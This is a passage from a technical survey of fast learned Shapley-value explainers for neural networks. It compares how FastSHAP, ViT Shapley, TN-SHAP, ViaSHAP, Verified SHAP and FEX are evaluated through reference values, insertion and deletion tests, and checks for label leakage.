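A few interactions were enough on the two tabular datasets, but on the photographs the additive model was still 18 percentage points behind, even with terms covering 3 × 3 patches.

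Enouen and Liu propose this comparison as a test of whether to trust Shapley values. They argue that if an additive model cannot match the original model, Shapley values oversimplify it. They acknowledge that a gap could also mean the additive model was poorly designed or trained. Nor does a gap make the Shapley values wrong, since Shapley values are meant to summarize interactions, not reproduce them. In synthetic tests with ten features, InstaSHAP learned Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP, but the target functions had limited interactions, which suits an additive model.

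### Tensor networks for small neighborhoods

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) presents TN-SHAP, a method that allows interactions of any order but fits its model only to a small neighborhood of inputs. The model is a multilinear function, which is linear in each transformed feature when the others are held fixed. It has a coefficient for every subset of the $d$ features, or $2^d$ in total. A tensor network stores these coefficients compactly as a chain or tree of small arrays. The size of the connections between the arrays, called the rank, limits how complicated the interactions can be.

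To find the Shapley value of feature $i$, the method replaces the entry of every other feature with its "absent" entry plus $t$ times its "present" entry. When the function multiplies these sums out, every coalition $S$ of the other features appears once, with a factor of $t^{|S|}$. Running the tensor network with feature $i$ present and again with it absent, and subtracting, gives

$$G_i(t)=\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}m_s\,t^s,$$

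where $m_s$ is the sum of the changes that feature $i$ causes when it joins coalitions of size $s$. The values of $G_i$ at $d$ different $t$ determine all the $m_s$, and weighting these as in the Shapley formula gives $\phi_i$.

With education and weekly hours as the only features, $G_1(t)=0.3+0.6t$. Evaluating it at $t=0$ and $t=1$ gives 0.3 and 0.9, so $m_0=0.3$ and $m_1=0.6$. Each has a weight of one half, so their weighted sum is 0.45.

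The calculation is exact for the tensor network, so any error comes from the fit and is subject to the same $2\varepsilon$ bound as surrogate error. Heidari and colleagues fit one network to 100 neighboring inputs with about 250 calls to the explained model, or about 2.5 per input. On a diabetes dataset, their estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the exact Shapley values.

TN-SHAP is reported to be 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampler that also estimates interactions, but these figures leave out the time to fit the network. On the diabetes data, a TN-SHAP explanation took 2.8 milliseconds without fitting and 68.2 with it. The sampler took 87.5 milliseconds with 100 model calls and was almost as accurate (0.990) for ordinary Shapley values. Including fitting, TN-SHAP was therefore only about 1.3 times faster for those values. The speedup could be larger if the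 model being explained takes longer to run, because TN-SHAP needs far fewer calls to it.

Setting the rank too low reduces accuracy more for interactions than for single-feature values. On a synthetic target, a network of rank 3 explained 96% of the variance in single-feature values but only 74% in three-way interactions. At rank 5, both figures were at least 99%. The method can also work poorly where the explained model changes abruptly, and it must be fitted again for each new neighborhood.

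### Models that predict by adding up their attributions

ViaSHAP needs no separate explainer. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) train a network to output one number per feature and class, and the prediction for each class is the sum of its numbers. A softmax or similar link function can then convert the sums into probabilities.

Without a link function, the network's value for a coalition is $v(S)=\sum_i\phi_i(x^S)$, where $x^S$ is the input with the missing features set to a baseline, by default their averages. The training loss is

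$$\text{prediction loss}+\beta\,\mathbb E_S\Bigl[\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The second term is the FastSHAP loss with the network as its own value function. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network that minimizes this term outputs the exact Shapley values of its own predictions. Adding the prediction loss need not change this, because the prediction depends only on the sum of the features' credit, which stays the same when credit moves between features. But the second term may also make the network more additive, as in the joint training of Fan and colleagues.

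Models that output their own Shapley values appear to lose little accuracy on tabular data. Alkhatib and colleagues compared seven models on 25 datasets, all with default settings. The top version of ViaSHAP used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a function on each connection instead of a single weight. This version had the best average rank, though its lead over the tree-based methods XGBoost and random forests was not statistically significant. It did significantly better than the same network trained without the Shapley term. Versions with standard layers ranked below all the competitors, so the result depends on the architecture.

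The network's attributions were generally close to converged KernelSHAP values for the same network, and significantly closer than those of a FastSHAP explainer trained on it. Raising $\beta$ made the network's attributions more accurate without hurting its predictions, but very large values prevented it from learning. Removing the link function also improved the attributions, probably because they were then on the same scale as the predictions.

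ViaSHAP cannot explain a model that is already in use. A bank that replaced its credit model with ViaSHAP would get explanations of the new model's decisions, but not of why the old model had rejected an applicant, even if both models made the same decision.

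## Accuracy against long-run sampled estimates

The most direct test of an explainer compares its attributions with the exact Shapley values. For a table with a dozen features, a tester can compute these by evaluating every coalition. When inputs are larger, the tester usually picks a few, runs KernelSHAP or permutation sampling on each until the estimates barely change, and measures how far the explainer's output is from those estimates. The sampler has to use the same value function as the explainer. Otherwise, part of the difference comes from their different definitions of a missing feature.

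An error of 0.02 is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers usually also run the sampler with smaller budgets and report how many model calls it needs to match the explainer's accuracy. A sampler that converges slowly needs more calls, which makes the explainer look better.

### Four ways to measure the difference

In their experiments with noisy labels, Covert and colleagues used four measures:

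- Squared error adds up the squared differences between the attributions and the reference values.
- Pearson correlation is 1 when the attributions are an exact increasing linear function of the reference values, and about 0 when the two are unrelated.
- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so only the order of the features matters.
- Sign agreement is the share of attributions that have the same sign as the reference value.

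They calculated each correlation separately for every input and then averaged over inputs.

Suppose the reference values for four features are $(0.50,\,0.03,\,0.02,\,-0.01)$. Three invented explainers each make a different kind of mistake:

| Output | Squared error | Pearson | Spearman | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every value: $(0.25,\,0.015,\,0.01,\,-0.005)$ | 0.063 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
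| 0.05 too high everywhere: $(0.55,\,0.08,\,0.07,\,0.04)$ | 0.010 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Features 2 and 4 swapped: $(0.50,\,-0.01,\,0.02,\,0.03)$ | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 50% |

Pearson and Spearman correlation don't detect a wrong scale or a constant shift. When one feature has a large attribution and three have attributions near zero, swapping values among the three barely changes squared error or Pearson correlation, because the large attribution dominates both. Spearman correlation drops sharply, because it gives the order of the three nearly irrelevant features as much weight as the position of the important one. Sign agreement ignores size, so noise around zero can lower it a lot without much practical harm. Squared error is hard to compare between datasets because it depends on the size of the attributions.

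### FastSHAP on four tables

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on tables of census records (12 features), bank marketing calls (17), news articles (60) and company bankruptcies (96). The models being explained were neural networks for two tables and boosted decision trees for the other two. The explainers were networks with two or three layers of 128 units. The researchers measured the average Euclidean distance between FastSHAP's estimates and KernelSHAP values from converged runs, then found how many model calls each sampling method needed to get equally close. The ranges of call counts cover the census, news and bankruptcy data.

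| Sampler | Model calls needed to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with pairing | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling, each order paired with its reverse | 200–500 |

The result varies several-fold depending on the sampler. The last row is the fairest comparison, since anyone who samples can reverse an order without extra computation.

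These numbers also show that the explainers were far from exact. On the bankruptcy data, even 500 calls are enough for only about five random orderings of the features. On the census data, 4,096 calls give the exact Shapley values, only two to three times as many as KernelSHAP needed to match the explainer.

The average absolute errors in the same paper work out to at most 0.7 percentage points of probability per attribution on the census data and 0.25 percentage points on the bankruptcy data. But if the attributions of the 96 bankruptcy features sum to a probability of 0.5, the average attribution is only about 0.5 percentage points, so a typical error would be half as large as a typical attribution.

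All of these comparisons used the surrogate as the value function, so they don't show whether FastSHAP works well for other games. Jethani and colleagues therefore trained explainers for three games on the marketing data. One used the surrogate, one used marginal removal, and one replaced missing features with a fixed baseline (the mean for numerical columns and the most common value for categorical ones). They compared each explainer with converged KernelSHAP values for the same game.

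FastSHAP had a similar advantage with all three ways of removing features. The samplers needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 model calls to match it. With marginal removal, each evaluation of $v$ takes many runs of the explained model, so the saving in computation could be larger. The test covers only one table with 17 features, but it shows that FastSHAP's accuracy does not depend on conditional removal.

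### Explainers for 196 image patches

Sampling converges much more slowly on images. On ImageNette, with 196 patches per image, Covert and colleagues used KernelSHAP with one million samples as the reference for 100 images. An explainer trained on labels estimated with only 512 samples each had about the same squared error as KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples, roughly 40 times as many. Explainers trained on more accurate labels matched KernelSHAP with up to 40,000 samples. The standard SHAP software uses 2,440 samples by default for an input of this size, so the explainer was considerably more accurate than what most users would get from KernelSHAP.

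Some of these gains could come from the explainer having seen a label for each training image, but it also did better than the noisy estimates on images outside the training set. For most training set sizes, it kept this advantage when both methods used the same amount of computation per image. The new images came from the same dataset, though, so they show the same ten kinds of objects in similar photographs.

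In earlier work, Covert and colleagues compared the ViT Shapley explainer with KernelSHAP on 100 random ImageNette images. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model calls to match the explainer's accuracy, or about 40,000 with pairing. The explainer's correlation with the reference was nearly 0.8 for the image's true class and nearly 0.7 on average for the other nine classes.

A correlation of 0.8 is good enough to find the main regions of an image but leaves many individual patches in the wrong order. KernelSHAP needs 120,000 model calls to match the explainer's accuracy, mostly because it converges slowly with 196 features. Even with pairing, the reference runs took between 300,000 and 1.2 million calls per image, or 30 minutes to 2 hours.

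The figures of 20,000 and 120,000 come from two studies with different setups, so they do not show that ViT Shapley is six times better than training on noisy labels. ViT Shapley trained on 3,200 coalitions per image instead of 512, and the two studies hid patches in different ways and used different reference runs. When Covert and colleagues later gave both training methods the same amount of computation, the errors were similar.

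### When squared error falls but rankings get worse

Covert and colleagues also trained explainers to predict Banzhaf values, which average the same changes in $v$ as Shapley values but give every coalition equal weight:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}}=\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The explainer had a lower squared error than its noisy labels, as the theory predicts. But it was worse than the labels on the other three measures, most importantly on both correlations, so its ranking of the patches was less accurate than the ranking in the labels it was trained on.

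The cause was the scale of the attributions. Most coalitions drawn from the 196 patches contain about half of them, and a classifier can often recognize a large object from half of the image. Adding one more patch then barely changes the classifier's output, so the Banzhaf values are tiny. They are much larger on a minority of images, which account for most of the squared error.

Suppose the vector of Banzhaf values has length 0.1 for 95 images and length 1 for another five. An explainer that is exactly right on the five and outputs zero for the rest has a total squared error of $95\times0.1^2=0.95$. If each image's noisy label has a squared error of 0.02, the labels have a total of $100\times0.02=2$. The explainer has less than half the labels' squared error, although it has learned nothing about 95 of the images and the labels contain some information about all 100.

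Shapley values avoid much of this problem. They give every coalition size the same total weight, including small coalitions where a single patch can change the prediction. Efficiency also makes them sum to $v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})$, which is similar for all images that the classifier recognizes with confidence. They avoid less of the problem when this difference varies a lot between inputs, as it can in tabular data where most predictions are close to the average.

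To fix the Banzhaf explainer, the researchers scaled each label to a length of one, separately for each class. The explainer's correlations then rose above those of the labels, but its squared error was now higher than theirs, and sign agreement was about the same.

The fix biases the labels because the length of a noisy label is also noisy. As with FF-SHAP's cosine loss, the explainer learns a slightly wrong direction and loses the original size of the attributions. In this case, the benefit of giving every image equal weight was greater than the harm from the bias.

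The same thing happened with LIME, an older method that fits a weighted additive model to the outputs on masked inputs. Its standard weighting for images treats all coalitions almost equally, so its attributions have the same uneven scale. Dividing by the length again improved the correlations modestly, at least when the labels were noisy. The original explainers for both methods would have seemed successful if judged only by squared error.

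### How far to trust the reference

Reference values from a sampler contain error. If this error is unbiased, its variance adds to the measured squared error, just as label noise adds to the training loss, so the explainer looks slightly worse than it is. This has little effect in the experiment with noisy labels, because KernelSHAP's variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so a million samples leave about 2% of the squared error that remains after 20,000.

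The ViT Shapley reference is less certain. Using a rule from Covert and Lee, the researchers stopped each run once the largest standard error fell below a chosen fraction, 0.1, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If an image's attributions have a standard deviation of a fifth of that gap, and all of them have the largest standard error the rule allows, even the exact Shapley values would have a correlation of only 0.89 with the reference. Noise in the reference may therefore explain part of the difference between 0.8 and 1. Running the sampler twice on the same images with different random seeds would show how much.

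Long sampling runs also limit the size of test sets. Taking a million samples for each of 100 ImageNette images required 100 million runs of the classifier. Labeling all 9,469 training images with 512 samples each took under 5 million, so checking the explainer took about 20 times as much computation as producing its labels. A hundred images are enough to estimate the average error roughly, but not to find rare failures. If the explainer is badly wrong on 1% of images, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

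Finally, comparing predictions with reference values computed on a surrogate cannot detect the surrogate's own errors. The marginal and baseline versions of the marketing test avoid this problem because they evaluate $v$ with the explained model itself.

### Provable bounds for small networks

The more recent *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampled reference with guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every Shapley value of a neural network, tightening them until they meet or time runs out. It computes these bounds using techniques from neural network verification, a field that tries to prove statements about a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once.

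To bound the Shapley value of feature $i$, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a single group that contains all coalitions of the other features.
2. Treat each undecided feature as a number anywhere between 0 (missing) and 1 (present), and follow this range through the network layer by layer. This gives limits on the change in output that feature $i$ can cause in any coalition of the group.
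3. Multiply the limits by the group's total Shapley weight and add up the results over all groups. The sums are a lower and an upper bound on $\phi_i$.
4. Pick a group with loose limits, choose an undecided feature and split the group into coalitions with and without that feature. Then return to step 2.

The weight in step 3 has a simple formula. If a group has fixed $s$ features, $r$ of them as present, its weight is

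$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

In the income example, education adds between 0.3 and 0.6 to any coalition, so the first bounds on its Shapley value are at best 0.3 and 0.6. Splitting on weekly hours gives two groups of coalitions, each with weight one half. Education always adds 0.3 in the group without weekly hours and 0.6 in the group with them. If the limits are tight, both bounds become $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.6=0.45$, the exact value, and the algorithm never has to split on month of birth.

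This is why the method can sometimes finish without evaluating every coalition. For a linear model, it needs no splits. In the worst case, it has to separate all the coalitions, and their number doubles with each added feature.

Boetius and colleagues tested it on small networks for tabular data. They explained ten inputs from each dataset, using marginal removal with 100 background rows. The table shows median times on one GPU for four of the datasets. A bound of ±10% means each Shapley value is known to within 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or exceeded the 600-second limit.

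| Dataset | Features | Evaluating every coalition | Bounds of ±10% | Bounds of ±1% | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Automobiles | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Sonar signals | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Evaluating every coalition was faster for up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that, while the verified method gave exact values for up to 25. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, the verified method even found exact values for 64 image regions in 34 seconds because the output was constant across many coalitions.

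Such bounds can be used to test an explainer without relying on a sampler having converged. An attribution outside them is certainly wrong, and the error in any attribution is at most its distance to the farther bound. But the bounds must be tight to be useful. With 60 features, an average attribution is likely to be less than 2% of the output, so bounds of ±10% can reveal only gross errors.

Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to measure the accuracy of samplers, but did not test an amortized explainer. LeverageSHAP, a newer relative of KernelSHAP, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. Results for the tree-based version of the regression-adjusted sampler by Witter and colleagues varied widely between datasets. Its strong results on tree models therefore do not guarantee good reference values for neural networks, and anyone who uses it for that purpose should check it against a second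 sampler.

The method should also work with surrogates that mark missing features with a fixed value, because the game such a surrogate defines is the same as baseline removal applied to the surrogate network. A tester could then measure an explainer's error on a small table without sampling noise, though the surrogate's own error would remain.

The time needed to compute exact values depends on the network's type and size as well as the number of features. On a mushroom dataset, exact values took 25 seconds for a plain network, 199 seconds for a larger one with residual connections and 670 seconds for one with tanh units. The method also failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features. One of these, a dataset of online news articles, comes from the same source as the news dataset in the FastSHAP tests. For the FastSHAP news dataset, and for vision transformers with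 196 patches, long sampler runs are still the practical reference.

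## Removal tests used when no reference values exist

Near-exact Shapley values for one large image can take hours to compute, so most studies of image explainers rely on removal tests. An insertion test starts with an empty input, adds features from the highest attribution to the lowest, and records the model's output after each step. A deletion test starts with the complete input and removes features in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the curve of the model's output against the fraction of features added or removed. If the top-ranked features drive the prediction, the output rises quickly during insertion and falls quickly during deletion, so a good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

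In the income example, the Shapley values rank education first, then weekly hours, then month of birth. Inserting the features in this order gives outputs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and the area under the curve is 0.65. Deleting them in the same order gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, with an area of 0.35. Reversing the ranking swaps the two areas.

Two related scores use the attribution values as well as their ranking:

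- Sensitivity-n removes many random sets of $n$ features and computes the correlation between the drop in the output and the sum of the removed features' attributions.
- Faithfulness is the same correlation over sets of all sizes.

Another test, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked features from every image in the dataset, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures how far accuracy falls.

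### FastSHAP on two image datasets

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on ImageNette and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with convolutional networks as the classifiers and 196 regions per image. For 1,000 images, they recorded how often the prediction for a partial image matched the original model's prediction for the whole image as regions were added or removed. They call the areas under the two curves inclusion and exclusion scores. The 95% intervals in their table extend at most 0.02 to either side of each score.

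| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 inclusion (higher is better) | ImageNette exclusion | ImageNette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, same surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP, regions set to zero | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
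| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

GradCAM highlights regions by weighting a convolutional network's internal feature maps with gradients. On ImageNette, it practically tied with FastSHAP on exclusion, and it was slightly ahead when the researchers measured the log-odds of the predicted class instead of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP clearly led on exclusion. KernelSHAP with the same surrogate had the best inclusion score on both datasets.

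The researchers also trained FastSHAP on between 5% and 95% of ImageNette's training images. With 25% of them, about 2,400 images, it still beat most of the other methods by a large margin on both scores, and with 10% it remained competitive. This may not carry over to other kinds of images. The explainer started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes ImageNette, so it had probably already learned from many of the same photographs. A good ranking may also need less data than accurate attribution values.

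### Why a better score need not mean better Shapley values

FastSHAP and KernelSHAP were estimating the same Shapley values here, and each scored better on one of the two tests. The tests can't show which method's estimates were closer to the exact values, because even the exact values do not always produce the best curve.

Suppose a classifier recognizes a dog from three patches: two eyes and an ear. The first visible eye adds 0.5 to the output, the second adds nothing, and the ear always adds 0.4. The Shapley values are 0.25 for each eye and 0.4 for the ear.

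| Ranking | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, eye, eye (exact Shapley values) | 0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.48 |
| Eye, ear, eye | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.62 |

The second ranking is wrong but has the better insertion score. A ranking scores well on insertion if it puts one copy of each useful piece of information first, while the Shapley values split the credit between the copies. Something similar may have happened on CIFAR-10. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with the SHAP software's default settings, which give noisy estimates for 196 regions. Noise scatters the top-ranked regions over the image, and a scattered sample can be enough to recognize an object. A noisy ranking does worse on exclusion than on insertion, because any part of the object that the ranking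 misses stays visible.

In direct measurements on ImageNette, trained explainers had lower error than KernelSHAP at its default sample size, though those measurements come from a vision transformer. If FastSHAP is also more accurate than KernelSHAP here, the inclusion test ranked the less accurate method first.

Better estimates can still improve both scores, so removal tests respond to estimation error even though they can't measure it. Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to convergence on 100 ImageNette images and compared its scores with those of ViT Shapley. KernelSHAP scored 0.990 on insertion and 0.589 on deletion, while ViT Shapley scored 0.985 on insertion and 0.691 on deletion.

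### ViT Shapley on three datasets

Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley with ten other methods on up to 1,000 test images per dataset, using the probability of the true class as the output. Some of the other methods use the transformer's attention weights, from the last layer or combined across layers (attention rollout). LRP passes the prediction backward through the network by fixed rules. RISE hides random sets of patches and scores each patch by the average prediction over the images in which it stayed visible. The 95% intervals in the table extend at most 0.022 to either side.

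| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion | Pets insertion | Pets deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.945 | 0.388 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.946 | 0.505 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 0.890 | 0.466 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 | 0.876 | 0.494 |
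| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 | 0.837 | 0.672 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.796 | 0.899 | 0.802 |
| GradCAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 | 0.837 | 0.717 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.845 |

ViT Shapley had the best deletion score on every dataset, and the best insertion score on all but Pets, where it tied with RISE. Insertion separates the methods poorly on ImageNette, where the large objects are so easy to recognize that even a random order scores 0.951. Deletion separates them better, and the gap is especially wide on the MURA X-rays.

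An explanation should also show which parts of an image support classes other than the correct one. Averaged over ImageNette's nine wrong classes, the insertion score was 0.093 for ViT Shapley, 0.023 for RISE and 0.005 for a random order. On Pets, ViT Shapley scored 0.052 and RISE 0.032. For MURA, the researchers explained the "abnormal" class on X-rays that the classifier had labeled normal. ViT Shapley's insertion score was 0.580, compared with 0.406 for RISE and 0.169 for a random order. Attention weights do not depend on the class, and most gradient methods gave similar maps for all classes, so neither group did well on this test.

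On ImageNette, ViT Shapley had a faithfulness score of 0.711 for the true class, but six other methods scored between 0.70 and 0.71. One of them was SmoothGrad, a gradient method that barely differed from a random order on insertion and deletion. The scores are probably this close because faithfulness mixes sets of removed patches of different sizes. Removing more patches usually lowers the probability of the true class, and if all attributions are positive, their sum grows with the number of patches removed. An explanation that gave every patch the same positive number would therefore probably score about 0.70 too.

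For the wrong classes, removing patches tends to raise the probability, so methods with only positive attributions fell to about −0.68. ViT Shapley scored 0.672, but by the same reasoning, giving every patch the same negative value would score about as well. Efficiency alone makes the attributions sum to the right total, which is enough for most of this score. Sensitivity-n avoids the problem by comparing only sets of the same size. ViT Shapley did best on it overall, although leave-one-out effects scored higher at one end of the range of sizes.

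### An evaluation model that resembles the surrogate

These tests, like the definition of the game, require a choice about how to represent a removed patch. Covert and colleagues used the surrogate to produce the insertion and deletion curves. Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluation model, but with the same loss as their surrogate and almost the same procedure. Both choices may favor explainers that learned from the surrogate.

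The two KernelSHAP rows in the FastSHAP table give an idea of the size of this effect, because they use the same sampler at the same settings and differ only in the value function. On CIFAR-10, switching from zeroed regions to the surrogate improved exclusion from 0.64 to 0.54 and inclusion from 0.78 to 0.86. That is a large part of the gap between typical methods in the table. The test cannot show whether the surrogate-based explanations score higher because the surrogate removes information better or because the same surrogate is used to score them.

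The evaluation model was trained with masks that kept each region with probability one half, so almost none of its training images were nearly empty or nearly complete. It has to extrapolate to such images at the ends of both curves.

Covert and colleagues made two checks that partly answer the objection. They repeated the accuracy tests with a separate evaluator unconnected to the original classifier, and ViT Shapley still had the steepest decline. They also tested the methods on a classifier trained on masked images from the start, which needed no surrogate. ViT Shapley again came first, with a deletion score of 0.736, but its lead over RISE, which scored 0.793, shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. This suggests that some of the original lead came from the mismatch between the classifier and its surrogate. The lead over LRP changed less, from 0.09 to 0.07.

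Changing how pixels are removed can change how the methods rank. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes tests of several attribution methods on a vision transformer, with nine replacements for missing pixels and 6,000 explanations. For both the transformer and a convolutional network, deletion rankings depended too much on the replacement to be reliable. Insertion rankings were somewhat more stable, though less so for the transformer. A ranking from a single removal method is therefore weak evidence of which explainer is better.

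### Explanations that contain the answer

A learned explainer receives the whole input, so it can identify the class and encode it in its choice of features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated this with L2X, which trains one network to select a few features together with another that predicts the class from those features alone. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel because the selector identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. The researchers proved that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selector for this kind of objective never needs to select more than one feature.

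EVAL-X is an evaluator designed to detect such codes. It is trained on random masks that are independent of the input, so the positions of the visible pixels carry no information during training and it cannot learn the code. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X fell to 11.4%, about the level of guessing. REAL-X, a selector introduced with EVAL-X, also trains its predictor on random masks, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. On chest X-rays, two radiologists almost always ranked REAL-X first and usually ranked L2X last.

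ROAR is vulnerable to the same problem, because the retrained classifier can learn the code. In the ViT Shapley experiments, several methods beat ViT Shapley at deletion after retraining. Covert and colleagues suspected that the deleted patches revealed the object's shape, so they retrained the classifier without positional embeddings, which tell a transformer where each patch was. ViT Shapley then produced the fastest decline when few patches were missing.

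In the same paper, Jethani and colleagues warned that a network that outputs the coefficients of a linear model for each input, much like FastSHAP, could also learn a code. The risk is greatest if the coefficients only have to reproduce the prediction for the complete input. In the income example, an explainer could assign all 0.70 to month of birth whenever it expects a high income. The total would be right, and the position of the 0.70 would reveal the prediction.

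The Shapley loss penalizes this because the same attributions have to fit random coalitions. For $(0,\,0,\,0.70)$, the average squared error over the six coalitions is 0.267, compared with 0.015 for the exact values. The surrogate also cannot adapt to the explainer, because it is trained first, with random masks. At the optimum, the attributions cannot contain an arbitrary code. Training on Shapley estimates gives similar protection, because the labels come from a sampler that uses no such code.

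In practice, however, an explainer does not reach the optimum, and its errors may depend on the class. If it cannot locate the evidence in an unusual photograph, it can lower its loss by outputting a map typical of the class. Such a map would misrepresent the input, and an independent evaluator should penalize it when the highlighted patches contain nothing useful.

### Leakage from exact Shapley values

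Even exact Shapley values can make a class look more likely than it is. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) trace this to explaining one class at a time. Features that are evidence against the chosen class get low attributions, so the top-ranked subset leaves them out.

Suppose the probability of disease is 0.8 given one feature alone, 0.2 given another alone, and 0.5 given both. The explanation of the true class ranks the first feature higher for a patient who has the disease and the second higher for a healthy patient. This ranking leaks the label, so a model given only the top feature assigns the true class a probability of 0.8 in both cases, although the full data support only 0.5.

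Many methods predicted the true class of heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes better from a subset of features than from all of them. This is a concern for ViT Shapley's main scores, because they use explanations of the true class. FastSHAP's image tests used the predicted class. This cannot leak the true label on average, but it can still overstate the model's confidence in an individual prediction.

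*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) traces the extra predictive power of encoding explanations to conditional dependence. Roughly, the choice of features carries information about the label beyond what the values of those features provide. An explanation can meet this standard for encoding even if the code is not deliberate.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath propose FastSHAP-KL, a variant that keeps the FastSHAP loss but defines a coalition's value as the negative KL divergence between the surrogate's class probabilities for the coalition and for the complete input. Each input then gets one set of attributions instead of one per class. The next table shows the area under the insertion curve, using the average log-likelihood of the true label. The first two methods explain the predicted class, and values closer to zero are better.

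| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP sampler, same kind of surrogate | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |

FastSHAP-KL was clearly better on the retinal photographs and slightly worse on the notes. FastSHAP itself did worse than the sampler on two of the three datasets, so its strong result on everyday photographs does not hold for all types of data. A user who wants to know what raises or lowers the probability of a particular disease still needs the class-specific version.

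An independent evaluator does not catch every form of encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes text explanations built to encode the prediction using how strongly each token is associated with a label. They passed the EVAL-X check, which flags a method when its scores drop by more than 10%, at every length from 10 to 100 tokens. Such tokens help predict the label even for an evaluator that has not learned the encoding, but the classifier may not have used them.

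### FEX and the current ranking

*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) describes FEX, a newer explainer that drops Shapley values and uses a training objective much closer to the removal tests. Its network outputs a probability of keeping each image patch. Training draws masks from these probabilities and runs the explained model on the masked images. Each mask's reward is the predicted probability of the class divided by the number of patches kept, and reinforcement learning makes masks with high rewards more likely.

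One study compared FEX with FastSHAP and other methods on a vision transformer and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The first score in the table is the area under the accuracy curve when the most important patches are removed first. For the second score, the least important patches are removed first, so a higher value is better.

| Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
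|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million training images | 0.322 | 0.730 |
| FEX, 50,000 training images | 0.357 | 0.689 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 training images | 0.459 | 0.708 |
| AttLRP (LRP for transformers) | 0.365 | 0.709 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.428 | 0.722 |
| RISE | 0.504 | 0.723 |
| GradCAM | 0.554 | 0.555 |
| Random order | 0.635 | 0.579 |

FEX trained on the full dataset was best on both scores. Pan and colleagues could not train FastSHAP on the full dataset because it was too slow, so the fair comparison is between the two explainers trained on 50,000 images. In that comparison, FEX was well ahead when the most important patches were removed first, but FastSHAP was ahead when the least important were removed first. The two were close in a test of how well the highlighted patches matched outlines of the objects. Covert and colleagues deliberately left out such tests because a model may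 rely on the background, which a correct explanation should then highlight.

FastSHAP no longer beat the gradient methods here. Integrated gradients and AttLRP were better on both scores, though AttLRP's lead on the second was less than 0.001. This may be because FastSHAP's explainer had only about 50 training images per class on ImageNet (50,000 images across 1,000 classes), compared with more than 900 on ImageNette. FastSHAP also used a U-Net while FEX used a vision transformer, but this probably mattered less, since FEX with a U-Net scored 0.335 and 0.713.

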